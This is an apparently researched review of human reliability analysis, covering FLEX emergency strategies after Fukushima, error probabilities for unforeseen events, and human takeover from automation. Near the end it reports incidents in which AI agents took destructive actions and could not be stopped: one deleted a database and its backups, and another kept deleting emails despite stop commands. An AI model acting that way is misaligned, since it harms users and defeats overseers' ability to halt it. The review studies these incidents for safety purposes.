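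*Probabilistic Modelling Approach for Human Actions in Emergency Management* (Grinberg, Acuña and Giménez, 2026) combines EMRALD and SPAR-H for a hypothetical site with two small reactors. It separates site, reactor and system-level actions. A control-room supervisor can decide about one reactor's own equipment, while a technical support centre or a higher authority decides which reactor gets a shared pump. This represents the conflicts over staff and seawater at Fukushima more closely. But because the design is at an early stage, the paper uses only four of SPAR-H's eight factors, omitting training and fitness for duty, among others.

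### How one action changes the odds of the next

One error can make the next more likely. In THERP and SPAR-H, the analyst accounts for this by choosing a level of dependence from a short list and then adjusting the HEP. Phoenix, an HRA method developed by a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), represents the causes of the dependence.

A Phoenix model has several layers. A diagram sets out the actions in an accident, and a tree divides each action into critical tasks. Fault trees then trace a failed task to a specific kind of mistake, such as misreading a procedure. A Bayesian network connects the mistakes to causes such as stress. It represents the mistakes and causes as variables joined by conditional probabilities, so learning the state of one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

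In *Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2025) used Phoenix to model a station blackout after an earthquake. Their model covers the usual attempts to restore power and the use of vehicles that carry a mobile power supply. It includes both control-room errors and obstacles such as an impassable road, and they calculated how these obstacles affect the human error probabilities (HEPs).

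*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (2026), a follow-up by Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, shows the calculation in detail for another job from a station blackout. Three operators open steam relief valves by hand, which takes about 128 turns of the valve. They must first follow the right procedure and then work the right valve. Both tasks depend on stress and on how well the team works together. Before the job, the chance of being "degraded" is 0.333 for stress and 0.438 for teamwork, based on a questionnaire.

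If the operators pass on information correctly during the first task, that is slight evidence that they are in good shape. By Bayes' rule, the new chance of degraded stress is

$$P(\text{stress}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{stress})\,P(\text{stress})}{P(\text{success})}$$

Cheng and colleagues calculate values of 0.323 for stress and 0.430 for teamwork, and the human error probability (HEP) for operating the wrong valve falls by 2 percent, from 0.000457 to 0.000447. This reduction is too large because they set the denominator to 1, while their table of conditional probabilities gives 0.987. With that denominator, the values are 0.327 for stress and 0.436 for teamwork.

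The first task was likely to succeed anyway, so its success is weak evidence about the crew. Failure would be much stronger evidence, because with the same table a garbled message raises the probability of degraded stress from 0.33 to 0.79 and that of degraded teamwork from 0.44 to 0.60. A causal model could improve on a fixed adjustment after such a failure, but in the example the operators reach the valve only if the first task succeeds.

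The method also lets stress, fatigue and workload change from one action to the next, which an analyst would need for an emergency lasting several days. The valve example does not use this feature, and Cheng and colleagues leave longer accident sequences to future work. An analyst would have to supply probabilities for how fast crew members tire and how much each failure unsettles them.

The HEP is also low because the conditions are easy. The room is at its normal temperature, nothing blocks the way, and the only mistake considered for the second task is choosing the wrong valve.

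### FLEX in a Spanish risk model

A group at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid wanted to know how much FLEX lowers a plant's overall risk. The group had worked with Spain's nuclear regulator to build a generic PRA of a Spanish pressurised-water reactor, using SPAR-H for human errors. In *Application of Probabilistic Safety Assessment to FLEX Strategies, Advanced Technology Fuels* (2024), Courtin Vega describes how the group adapted SPAR-H to FLEX.

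Courtin Vega's version of SPAR-H raises the nominal HEPs fivefold, to 0.05 for diagnosis and 0.005 for action. It also raises several multipliers and treats failure as certain when training is poor. It adds factors for teamwork, working conditions such as heat or flooding, and the intensity of an earthquake or other external event. Courtin Vega bases the changes on earlier proposals for adapting SPAR-H, including versions for fires and for accidents after core damage.

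For a crew under high stress with an incomplete procedure, ordinary SPAR-H gives an action HEP of 0.001 × 2 × 20 = 0.04. The adapted version gives 0.005 × 5 × 20 = 0.5. Part of this increase double-counts stress, because the group raised both the nominal value and the stress multiplier to allow for greater stress. Fatigue gets no more weight than before, because the multiplier for degraded fitness stays at 5, even though Courtin Vega lists long manual control of a pump and long walks among the causes of fatigue.

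In *Application of FLEX Strategies to Cope with a Station Blackout (SBO) Situation*, Courtin, Queral and colleagues first analyzed FLEX for one type of accident, the loss of grid power, and found that it cut the frequency of core damage from such accidents by 88 percent. In *Risk Reduction by Means of FLEX Strategies in Pressurized Water Reactors*, Courtin, Queral and García-Herranz (2023) extended the analysis to all accidents that start inside the plant at full power. They found that FLEX cut the total frequency of core damage by 89 percent, from about once in 78,000 years to once in 730,000.

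Portable generators contribute almost none of this reduction. Emergency power and load shedding on their own cut the total by 0.1 percent, because in the model the grid has a good chance of returning in time. Extra ways of feeding the steam generators cut it by 50 percent, and refilling a tank of emergency cooling water cuts it by 51 percent. Courtin and colleagues attribute the 50 percent cut mainly to the plant's diesel fire pump, which is more reliable than the portable pump and does not have to be towed into place. Other PRAs give very different results. Courtin and colleagues cite a study of two Korean designs in which portable equipment reduced the total by only 9 and 10 percent. For one of those designs, it cut the risk from blackouts by 73 percent, so the overall benefit depends heavily on how much of a plant's risk comes from blackouts.

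### How much the human error matters

Courtin and colleagues warn that their results depend strongly on the HEPs and recommend testing this. Their own sensitivity analysis adds and removes strategies but leaves the HEPs alone. A rough version is possible with their inputs. Suppose that the steam generators can get water only from the portable pump, with an HEP of 0.50, or from the fire pump, with an HEP of 0.15. Over 24 hours the equipment itself fails with a probability of about 0.39 for the portable pump and 0.05 for the fire pump. If all these failures are independent and neither pump is away for maintenance, the results are:

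| Human error | Portable pump fails | Fire pump fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| HEPs as in the model | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| HEPs twice as high | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Where these pumps are the last defence, the frequency of core damage changes in the same proportion. It is about seven times as high with the model's HEPs as with perfect crews, and doubling the HEPs raises it by a further factor of two and a half. The true effect could be larger, because a crew that misjudges the situation might fail with both pumps.

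For a single portable generator, the HEP matters less. Courtin and colleagues use 0.053 for moving, connecting and operating it, and the other studies they list range from 0.0034 to 0.81. The generator fails to start or to run for 24 hours about 28 percent of the time, according to data from the owners of US reactors. The overall chance of failure is 0.28 with the lowest HEP, 0.32 with 0.053 and 0.86 with the highest, so choosing between the lowest HEP and 0.053 makes little difference.

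The choice of scenario can move an HEP across much of that range. In their comparison, Courtin and colleagues give the NRC panel's HEP for the generator as 0.42, the sum of the panel's values for a flood. Their model covers accidents that start inside the plant, so the panel's fair-weather values, which sum to about 0.20, are a better match.

Like other PRAs of this kind, the model follows each accident for only 24 hours, so it does not capture how the risk changes when the same people have to keep pumps running for several days. It accounts for time mainly through the analyst's judgement of whether a crew has enough of it. *Quantitative risk reduction by means of recovery strategies*, an earlier study that followed accidents as they unfolded, found that the time needed to install portable equipment was a key factor in whether FLEX succeeded.

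## Whether an unforeseen situation can be given an error probability

All of these methods start with an emergency that somebody has already imagined. The staff at Fukushima faced one that the people who wrote their manuals had ruled out. How well HRA works for an unforeseen situation depends on what exactly nobody foresaw.

Sometimes only the setting is unexpected, as when staff who have practised switching off battery loads have to do it in a flood. Sometimes staff know the action but have to use it in a way nobody planned, such as bringing out a FLEX pump because the plant's ordinary pumps have broken down without any flood, storm or other external hazard. And sometimes they have to invent the action, as workers at Fukushima did when they powered gauges from car batteries.

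An action that staff invent at one plant may be routine at another. At Fukushima, staff improvised a way to inject water with fire engines. Some British stations had long had fire-hose connections on key heat exchangers, in case the main and backup cooling systems failed after a shutdown. Reid reports that EDF Energy had fully assessed their use and included it in its safety cases, the formal arguments that a plant is safe enough to run. FLEX has since turned several of the 2011 improvisations into procedures, but the next accident may require different improvisations.

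Many improvisations are small. One member of the NRC's 2018 panel gave the example of a socket wrench missing from a tool bag. A worker can fetch another from the warehouse, so the job is still feasible, but the walk takes ten minutes of a 30-minute margin, and in a flood the warehouse may be out of reach. An analyst can allow for such delays by widening the range of times the job might take, without predicting which tool will be missing.

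### Four things an HEP needs

To estimate a human error probability (HEP), an analyst has to name the action, say what counts as success, describe the conditions, and have some data or experience of similar work. The table applies these requirements to three examples.

| Requirement | Shedding loads in a flood | Closing the same breakers when grid power unexpectedly returns | Powering a gauge from car batteries |
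|---|---|---|---|
| A named action | Yes | Yes | Not before the accident |
| A test of success | Yes, all the listed breakers are open | Roughly, the equipment works again without damage | Only for the goal, a correct reading in time |
| Conditions someone can describe | Mostly | No | No |
| Data or experience | Some, including error rates for breakers | Little | Almost none |

The panel gave load shedding in a flood an HEP of 0.08. It would not estimate one for closing the breakers again, although that is physically much the same job in reverse. According to Xing and colleagues, the experts thought staff would not know which systems were running or which would start by themselves when power came back. Restoring equipment in the wrong order could do major damage, and no single procedure could cover every state the plant might be in. The experts expected most crews to finish shedding loads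 and stay with FLEX.

Clearing debris is closer to ordinary work but has a similar problem. The panel clearly defined failure as not removing the debris within the time margin, but nobody could specify how much debris there would be, or whether floodwater would bring more after the crew had finished. Reid makes the same point about the vehicles that carry EDF Energy's backup equipment to a damaged site. They are very capable, but a severe enough hazard would stop any vehicle, so the company can make a formal claim for them only against an event of a stated size.

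Before 2011, an analyst would have been unlikely to list "power the water-level gauge from car batteries" as an action. The analyst could instead have set a goal, such as getting a correct water-level reading within two hours, and asked how likely staff were to achieve it by any means. This goal gives a clear test of success, under which the misleading reading at unit 1 would have counted as a failure. But to estimate the probability, the analyst would have needed to know which equipment would still work and what else staff could find to use, such as batteries in parked cars.

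Statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief might reject these requirements, because a person can have a belief about something that has never happened. An analyst can therefore always state an HEP, but other people may learn very little from it. In a PRA, a 0.5 obtained by averaging the panel's 0-to-1 range for debris looks the same as a 0.5 obtained from a hundred trials.

The data requirement is also a matter of degree. Levine (2025) points out in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* that analysts lack validated models and data for HRA in general. For a rehearsed action, they can at least argue about whether the most similar data are similar enough to use.

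### The dispute about unfamiliarity

The NRC's project team gave the panel a scale for how unfamiliar a scenario is. At the low end, staff may not know the place where they have to work, or may have to unlearn a habit. Further up, the event develops unpredictably. At the "high" level, staff could have known about this type of event, but the actual event differs from what they expect. The team's example was using FLEX equipment in an event it was not designed for. The top level is an "unknowable" scenario, in which staff have no mental model of what is happening and need innovative strategies.

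One panel member wanted to remove the factor. This expert argued that an analyst cannot put a number on it if it refers to events that nobody could anticipate, "because we don't know what we don't know". The expert added that other factors, like training and stress, already cover anything knowable, such as a lack of practice.

The first half of this argument does not distinguish between what surprises the crew and what surprises the analyst. An analyst can write a simulator session in which the only working gauge is wrong, run it without warning, and count how many crews are misled. The event surprises the crews, but the analyst can still measure its effect. If the analyst has not thought of the event either, there is nothing to rate, and the panel member is right. The top level of the scale covers both cases.

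The complaint about overlap is fair where the scale mentions rarely performed tasks, because an analyst may already have counted them under training. But a crew that has practised every task can still be confused by an odd combination of failures, which is roughly how Xing and colleagues describe an unfamiliar scenario. Another expert opposed merging factors in this way because it would make different situations harder to tell apart.

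The NRC kept scenario familiarity in IDHEAS-ECA, which assigns a base HEP of 0.35 to physical work in an extremely rare event. This is defensible as a rough value for an event that the analyst can describe but the crew have never faced. It has no clear meaning for an event that nobody can describe, and an analyst who uses it there still credits the crew with a 65 percent chance of doing the work correctly.

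Cornelia Ryser of the Swiss nuclear regulator made a related distinction between situational and fundamental surprises at a workshop of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), summarised in NEA's *Human Performance under Extreme Conditions with Respect to a Resilient Organisation* (2015). A situational surprise, such as a diesel generator failing to start, comes at an unexpected moment but fits what people already believe. A fundamental surprise shows people that their beliefs were wrong. Ryser put Fukushima in the second category. Its planners had believed, for instance, that DC power would never fail.

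An analyst can reasonably account for a situational surprise by raising an ordinary error rate, because staff still have the same task but it is harder. After a fundamental surprise, their task may be different, and the ordinary error rate may apply to a task they are no longer attempting.

### Scenarios that never reach the human reliability analyst

PRA teams often don't get as far as choosing an HEP, because they screen out scenarios that seem too rare to matter. In *PSA Technology Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, Siu, Marksberry and colleagues (2013) warned that teams would probably have screened out a scenario like Fukushima. The National Research Council found this warning persuasive, and also quotes their point that the first list of scenarios must not be "unduly biased by prior expectations regarding what's likely to be important".

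For example, suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, all its diesels then fail one time in 1,000, and the batteries fail one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all three once in 100 million years, and the team drops the scenario. But if a wave that floods both diesels and batteries and cuts the grid connection arrives once in 1,000 years, the true frequency is at least 100,000 times higher.

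Feary and Roth (2014) make this criticism of risk assessment more widely in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, a paper from NASA and a cognitive engineering consultancy. They argue that many risk figures assume independent, improbable failures, whereas many recent accidents involved several degraded components or circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

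The National Research Council wants analysts to search for the kinds of situations that have troubled people in real accidents, and says that methods for doing so already exist. IDHEAS-ECA includes such a search. In it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells analysts to look for variations on the PRA's scenario and for well-meant actions that would disable something the plant needs. People might take such an action because they have competing goals or cannot foresee all its consequences. The crew at Fukushima's unit 3 took this kind of action when they stopped a working pump. An analyst could have written down that scenario before 2011 and tried to estimate its HEP.

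A search also needs a stopping point. EDF Energy spent time on "what if" scenarios with wind and flooding worse than it expected to see once in 10,000 years. Reid calls the effort fruitless, because someone could always imagine a more extreme event.

Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) argue in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that a focus on extreme events can miss the risk from smaller hazards combined with other failures. At Onagawa, another Japanese plant, the 2011 tsunami did not rise above site level, but water still surged past a barrier and caused significant flooding. The earthquake had also cut several power lines. Inspections of US plants after Fukushima found that failed seals could create a significant risk in floods well below the level the plants were designed for. An analyst can find combinations like these by walking around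 the plant, which is more useful than assuming an even higher tsunami.

Feary and Roth propose starting with a work domain analysis. The analyst sets out the plant's goals, the functions that serve each goal, and the systems that could perform each function, without assuming any particular accident. The analyst can then look for conflicts between goals and for work that requires close cooperation between people who are far apart. A team that included Roth did this while designing a navy ship. At a nuclear plant, such an analysis could show that venting a containment conflicts with protecting people nearby, even if no one had considered a tsunami.

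The same analysis can help designers choose what to display, so that operators can look for another way to perform a function when the usual system is unavailable. It doesn't estimate how often a difficult situation will occur or how likely people are to fail in it, so an analyst would still need the methods already described to calculate an HEP.

### Improvisation as recovery

Simon French of Manchester Business School writes in a review of the field that early HRA analysts treated a person like any other component that could fail. But a person, unlike a pump, can improvise, for example by finding a new use for a car battery. The National Research Council therefore objects to treating people as the "weak link" and wants analysts to better model how people contribute to recovery. Feary and Roth make the same objection in nearly the same words, so the two publications are not really independent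 support for it.

To credit an improvised recovery in a PRA, an analyst needs a probability for an action that nobody has identified. Siu and colleagues (2016) think that expert users of a method such as IDHEAS could in principle account for the need to innovate. But they say that analysts lack guidance for doing this, and that the guidance would lack a technical basis.

Their review of the accident also shows why ingenuity is an uncertain defence. Staff had to work out valve positions as they went along, with too little time to check whether water would flow elsewhere, as some of the seawater at unit 1 may have done. Some contractors who knew where to find equipment had also gone, because the evacuation was uncoordinated.

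It can even be hard to decide whether an improvisation succeeded. Vehicles with mobile power supplies began to reach Fukushima about six hours into the blackout, but staff got the first connection working only minutes before the explosion at unit 1 damaged it. The staff had done what they set out to do, but it barely helped the reactors. An analyst who wanted a success rate for improvisation would have to judge many cases like this one.

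Accounts of ingenuity can also make it seem more dependable than it is, since three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi despite the improvisation. Staff at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant avoided a severe accident. At the NEA workshop, Ryuji Kubota attributed this to both good decisions and the equipment that was available. A PRA that credited people for their resourcefulness would therefore also have to model the equipment they still had.

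Another speaker, the consultant Jon Berman, noted that plants avoid relying on knowledge-based behaviour in normal operation because it is unreliable, but expect it in an emergency. He thought high stress might produce different types of error, and listed the applicability of HRA methods among the gaps in knowledge.

### What to do without a good number

The simplest course is to assume failure. This is a sensible precaution if the aim is to show that a plant is safe enough even without help from its staff, but it can mislead people who are choosing between improvements to the plant. Siu and colleagues criticise "game over" models, in which any flood above a certain height damages the core.

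Suppose water comes over a flood wall once in 10,000 years, and a higher wall would reduce this to once in 50,000. A "game over" model assumes that nothing can save the reactor once water is over the wall, so in that model the higher wall prevents 8 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years. If staff could save the reactor half the time, the higher wall would prevent only 4. For the same reason, the model shows no benefit from better pumps or training.

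EDF Energy assumes failure more selectively. According to Reid, it makes no claim for people wading through floodwater, and finds it hard to justify a claim for even a simple outdoor task in winds above force 11, a violent storm. Where possible, it relies on work before or after the storm instead. It typically claims a failure probability of 0.1 for its flexible equipment, which is enough when the emergency itself is rare.

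Reid says such a claim is straightforward to justify once a task is shown to be feasible, though the company usually also checks it with a standard HRA method. The check is necessary because a feasible task can still fail most of the time.

For debris, the panel gave a range from 0 to 1, which is more candid than assuming failure. But if core damage follows whenever the action fails, using the average of 0.5 in a PRA halves the calculated risk compared with assuming failure, even though there is no new information.

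Suppose the plant then adds a second action about which nobody knows anything, and either action would save the core. If the model treats the two unknown HEPs as unrelated, the chance that both actions fail is 0.25. If both actions have the same unknown HEP, *p*, the average chance that both fail is

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = \frac{1}{3}$$

so the second action is worth less than the first calculation suggests.

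A wide range is more useful if the plant can narrow it with trials. If the plant starts from the panel's range and observes *f* failures in *n* independent trials, the average HEP becomes (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in a row would bring it down to 0.1. A plant could run eight trials of clearing a specified pile of debris, but not of an action that nobody has invented yet.

For debris, an analyst can do better by considering a family of scenarios. The values below are made up for illustration.

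| Condition of the route | Share of events | HEP | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light debris | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Heavy debris | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Impassable | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Something nobody thought of | 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.10 |

The total HEP is between 0.137 and 0.237. This range is much narrower than 0 to 1 because the analyst has confined complete ignorance to one row. Its width, 0.10, equals the share of events in that row, so a reader can see how much of the answer depends on unforeseen situations. Somebody still has to choose that share, and past experience may be a poor guide to it. But for a known action whose conditions vary, this approach seems better than giving either a single HEP or none.

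It helps much less when staff must invent the action, because most of the probability then belongs in the last row. The NEA report proposes preparing people to improvise, without claiming to predict how often they will succeed. At the workshop, Jean Pariès of the consultancy Dédale argued that plants usually react to a surprise by planning more responses, which may make it harder to cope with the next one. He wanted organisations to keep spare capacity and let people change the plan, while accepting that nobody can know in advance what the response will be.

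The practical advice includes planning the first steps of a response, to give people something useful to do while they get over the shock. Managers should stop regularly to ask whether the plan still fits the situation, and someone should watch for teams that are exhausted or stuck. Plants should also list equipment that could serve another purpose, such as fire pumps. In simulator tests at the Halden Reactor Project, crews could tire after about an hour of trying to make sense of an event, and those who got stuck struggled to recover. A technical adviser who stayed somewhat independent of the crew could help.

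Reid takes a similar approach to equipment for unknown hazards. EDF Energy tries to make this equipment easy to understand, tolerant of mistakes and usable in as many conditions as possible.

However, a PRA gives no credit for preparation whose effect has not been quantified. A manager who compares options by their calculated effect on risk will see a benefit from a higher flood wall and none from a week of exercises. NEA lists indicators of resilience as a research topic. It also says that regulators may need a different kind of oversight, since they normally check whether an organisation meets criteria set in advance.

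Exercises could provide a partial measure. A plant might give its staff a goal, take away the usual ways of achieving it, and record whether they find another in time. If they failed in 6 of 20 varied exercises, the failure rate would be 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.54. That rate would not be an HEP for a real accident, because the organisers choose the surprises and nobody is in danger. Repeating the exercises could still show whether staff were getting better at improvising.

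Such exercises are useful only if staff sometimes fail, but the workshop's participants asked whether training people to the point of failure might harm their performance and learning. They also saw ethical limits to making an exercise frightening enough to be realistic.

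## When an AI system hands control back to a person

Researchers can stage a surprise handback much more easily than a surprise nuclear accident. A volunteer watches a simulated ferry or sits in a simulated car, the automation fails, and a computer records what the volunteer does. Researchers can then count how often volunteers fail in a known number of attempts, which analysts of FLEX could almost never do. But the volunteers usually expect something to go wrong, and they have often practised the response a few minutes earlier.

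### An autonomous ferry in a canal

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 32 people on a simulated version of milliAmpere2. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology built this small passenger ferry to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim by itself. Half the participants were licensed navigators and half regularly played computer games. They watched the ferry from a control room on shore and could press a button to take over and steer with a joystick.

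In every test scenario, the ferry slowed to a stop when another boat came within 40 metres, to let it pass. This left the ferry in the way of a second boat. The software could deal with only one boat on a collision course, so the second boat would hit the ferry unless the operator took over.

The experimenters varied five conditions: participants' backgrounds, how long they watched before the trouble began (5 or 30 minutes, to test the effect of boredom), how much they had to supervise, whether a takeover request appeared on the screen, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds before the collision. The table shows the share of operators who took over too late, after the boats had collided.

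| Time available | Supervising | With a request | Without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One ferry, light traffic | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries, heavy traffic | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 60 seconds | Either | 0 | 0 |

Ten tests ended in a collision before the operator took over, and three ended in a collision afterwards. Each share must therefore be based on only a few tests. For example, there would be ten early collisions if each share of 0.25 came from four tests and the share of 1.00 came from eight. The 95 percent confidence interval would then be about 0.01 to 0.81 for each share of 0.25, and 0.63 to 1 for the share of 1.00.

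At face value, the missing request and the extra ferries each raised the share by 0.25 on its own, but together they raised it by 1.00. A method that adds the effects of separate conditions, as IDHEAS-ECA does, would underestimate their combined effect. But the intervals are so wide that each condition's true effect could be 0.5, in which case adding them would be correct.

An analyst could also report very different HEPs for the same people in the same tests, depending on what counts as success. With 60 seconds available, nobody took over late, but Cheng and colleagues' model still rates 31 percent of those takeovers as inadequate because the ferry was already within about 15 metres of another boat. For the steering that followed, averaged over all conditions, the model gives a 0.13 chance of a collision and only a 0.12 chance of an adequate manoeuvre, defined as keeping about 15 metres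 from both boats and following a plan.

Navigators and gamers did not differ significantly on any measure. Sixteen people per group is too few to rule out a moderate difference, but neither group had supervised this ferry before, and that experience may matter more than experience steering ships. Boredom had no clear effect on its own. Among people who took over in time, those who had watched for 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats more often than those who had watched for 5 minutes, but this was probably chance. Half an hour is also short compared with a working shift.

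None of these error rates includes failing to notice the takeover request, which is one of the most important ways to fail. Cheng and colleagues told participants to keep watching the screens, made sure they could see and hear the request, and then assumed that they saw and heard it. Somebody who supervises a ferry that almost never needs help might be looking elsewhere when the request comes.

The experimenters planned every takeover. The participants didn't know when the second boat would come, but they had trained on the simulator and knew that taking over was their job. In Ryser's terms this was a situational surprise, and it wouldn't have shown them that their basic beliefs about the ferry were wrong.

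### Drivers who get no warning

A car with Level 3 automation drives itself but can require the driver to take over. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator study of such takeovers with 72 participants, which used an HRA framework. The chance of a collision was 6 percent when drivers got a timely warning and up to 52 percent when they didn't. Heavy traffic increased drivers' mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warning.

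Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each participant made four drives of about five minutes. At a random moment in each drive, the researchers shortened the gap the car kept from the one in front. In half of the drives, the driver received a message to brake when the car in front slowed and a collision was less than five seconds away, and in the rest no message appeared.

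These failures were less surprising than they seem, because the participants had practised responding to a takeover request just before the test and the car then failed on every drive. By the second or third drive, an attentive person would have expected another failure.

The drivers also lost trust in the automation. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74 percent before the drives to 28 percent afterwards. A driver who has just seen the automation fail three times will presumably watch it closely on the fourth drive, so an HEP based on all four drives is probably too low for a driver whose car has worked well for months.

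*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fatal crash that followed months of successful use. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly and posted videos praising it. The simulator studies show that warnings help people who are expecting to act, but on the last trip this driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Autopilot then drove the car under a lorry's trailer.

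A German study by the vehicle-testing company DEKRA and Dresden University of Technology came closer to testing a real surprise (*Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving*, DEKRA, 2024). People read or answered emails while the car drove several uneventful laps. They then got a takeover request, which for some of them was a false alarm. After a few more quiet minutes, the car drifted slowly towards oncoming traffic without warning. DEKRA found that performance varied between people and that reading or emailing made the fault harder to notice. The fault was still not a complete surprise, because the earlier request had reminded everyone that they might have to take over.

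Other researchers are working on how to set the time allowed and calculate the HEP. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review how much time drivers need to take over. *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM* (2025) offers a way to estimate HEPs for Level 3 takeovers from data and expert opinion, the latter of which the NRC panel also used.

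### The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, analyses an unplanned takeover from automation. It covers the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that happened within a few months of each other, on 10 March 2019. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that it was pointing too high. MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not an AI system that learns, but the pilots had to take over from automation that their training had not covered.

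Shortly after take-off the left sensor failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. MCAS used only the left sensor and pushed the nose down. The captain only partly corrected this, and MCAS acted again. The first officer then suggested switching off the electric motor that MCAS controlled, as the checklist required. Doing so stopped MCAS.

By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual wheel that would have raised the nose. They had left the automatic throttle on, although the procedure required them to disconnect it. They switched the electric motor back on to help turn the wheel, MCAS activated for the last time, and they could not recover from the dive.

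Jafarli and Al-Douri used Phoenix, which models layers of causes behind each mistake, to divide the checklist into five tasks and estimate an HEP for each. High stress and poor attention raised the chance of mishandling the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008. HEPs were lowest for holding the column and switching off the motor, and highest for turning the manual wheel.

They consider the low values reasonable because the crew succeeded at those two tasks. But they did the analysis already knowing the outcome, so this agreement is weak evidence that the method could have predicted it. The highest value has a different problem. If air pressure had made the wheel impossible to turn, the task was no longer feasible, and even a better-trained crew would have failed. The avoidable human failure came earlier, when the crew left the throttle on.

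The analysis also starts with the correct checklist already chosen. The pilots first had to work out that they needed this checklist while a warning device shook the control column and the captain's display showed false readings. MCAS never handed control back. It kept acting until the crew cut its power, and it acted again when they restored the power. An analyst has to model what the automation does after the person intervenes, but Jafarli and Al-Douri leave failures of automation and AI to future work.

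### Stopping an AI agent

People who use AI agents, which do tasks such as changing files or sending messages with little supervision, can face the same problem. Wang and colleagues classified 695 publicly reported incidents with chatbots and agents. In 60 of them, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The system was working largely on its own in 54 of those 60. In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or transfer control to a person failed.

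In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an AI alignment director at Meta saw an agent start deleting the contents of her inbox. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At an Australian telecommunications company, a program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

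These takeovers were real surprises, but we can't calculate a human error probability (HEP) from the incidents. The collection contains failures that someone reported publicly, and nobody knows how many people stopped an agent in time without reporting it. An incident can also belong to more than one category.

The incidents show that analysts need to check first whether intervention is feasible. If an agent does its damage in nine seconds and the user learns of it afterwards, the probability of failing to intervene is 1 for any user, and counting that failure as human error would be misleading. The woman with the inbox could have stopped the agent if she had had a stop control that worked from her phone.

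Other research on agents covers parts of the problem. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), people helped robots directed by a language model, but the researchers told them to intervene only when a robot asked. The experiment therefore tests expected handbacks and cannot show whether people would notice a failure that the robot had missed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveyed people who read short accounts of agents going wrong and said how likely they would be to delegate such work again. The survey measures attitudes and gives no success rate.

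### Why AI is hard to fit into HRA

*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) identifies several obstacles. The most basic is that HRA methods have fixed lists of task types and performance-influencing factors, and AI is not on them. An analyst can put AI under an existing heading, such as display design, task complexity, training, or perhaps teamwork, but nobody had AI in mind when setting the values for those headings.

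The estimated error probability can depend on which headings the analyst chooses. Suppose an operator has to work out what an AI system has just done, and the system gives little explanation. SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis. The analyst could attribute the difficulty to a poor display or to the operator's lack of experience with the system. Each has a multiplier of 10, so choosing either one gives 0.1, while choosing both gives 1.

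A second obstacle is that people have only a limited understanding of the AI system. Nobody can reliably predict everything that a system with millions or billions of parameters will do, so it may lead people into kinds of error that the analysis omits. By contrast, a FLEX analyst could at least walk the route from the shed to the pump connection and see what might block it.

The third obstacle is that some systems keep learning. An analysis of how people work with such a system can soon be out of date, and operators have to keep updating their own knowledge too. Even if the system stays the same, people may rely on it more as they get used to it. Skogstad and colleagues expect this to happen gradually, until the greatest danger is a person "not realizing you should have taken control". They warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act.

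A made-up example shows how much lost practice could matter. Suppose a system hands back control 100 times a year and the operators, who get plenty of practice, fail one time in 100. That is one failed takeover a year. Engineers then improve the system so that it hands back control only once a year, but the operators are now out of practice and fail half the time. The number of failed takeovers has only halved, to one every two years, despite the hundredfold drop in handovers.

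*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) argues that most modern HRA methods start from the human's role, so analysts can still use them whatever technology the machine contains. AI may not add any ways of failing that ordinary automation lacks. This is convincing for an AI controller with limited inputs and outputs, such as one that keeps the water in a tank at a set level, but less so for an agent that chooses its own steps, because the person who takes over may first have to find out which steps it chose.

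Bye also doubts whether people can intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and offers what he calls a "wild idea" for keeping them alert. A language model could give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice, so that they would always have to check it.

*AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a single slide from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in the NRC's records, links the same concern to situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. According to the slide, people have less situation awareness when they work with automation and AI, so they take over less well. The slide contains no data, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate the size of the effect.

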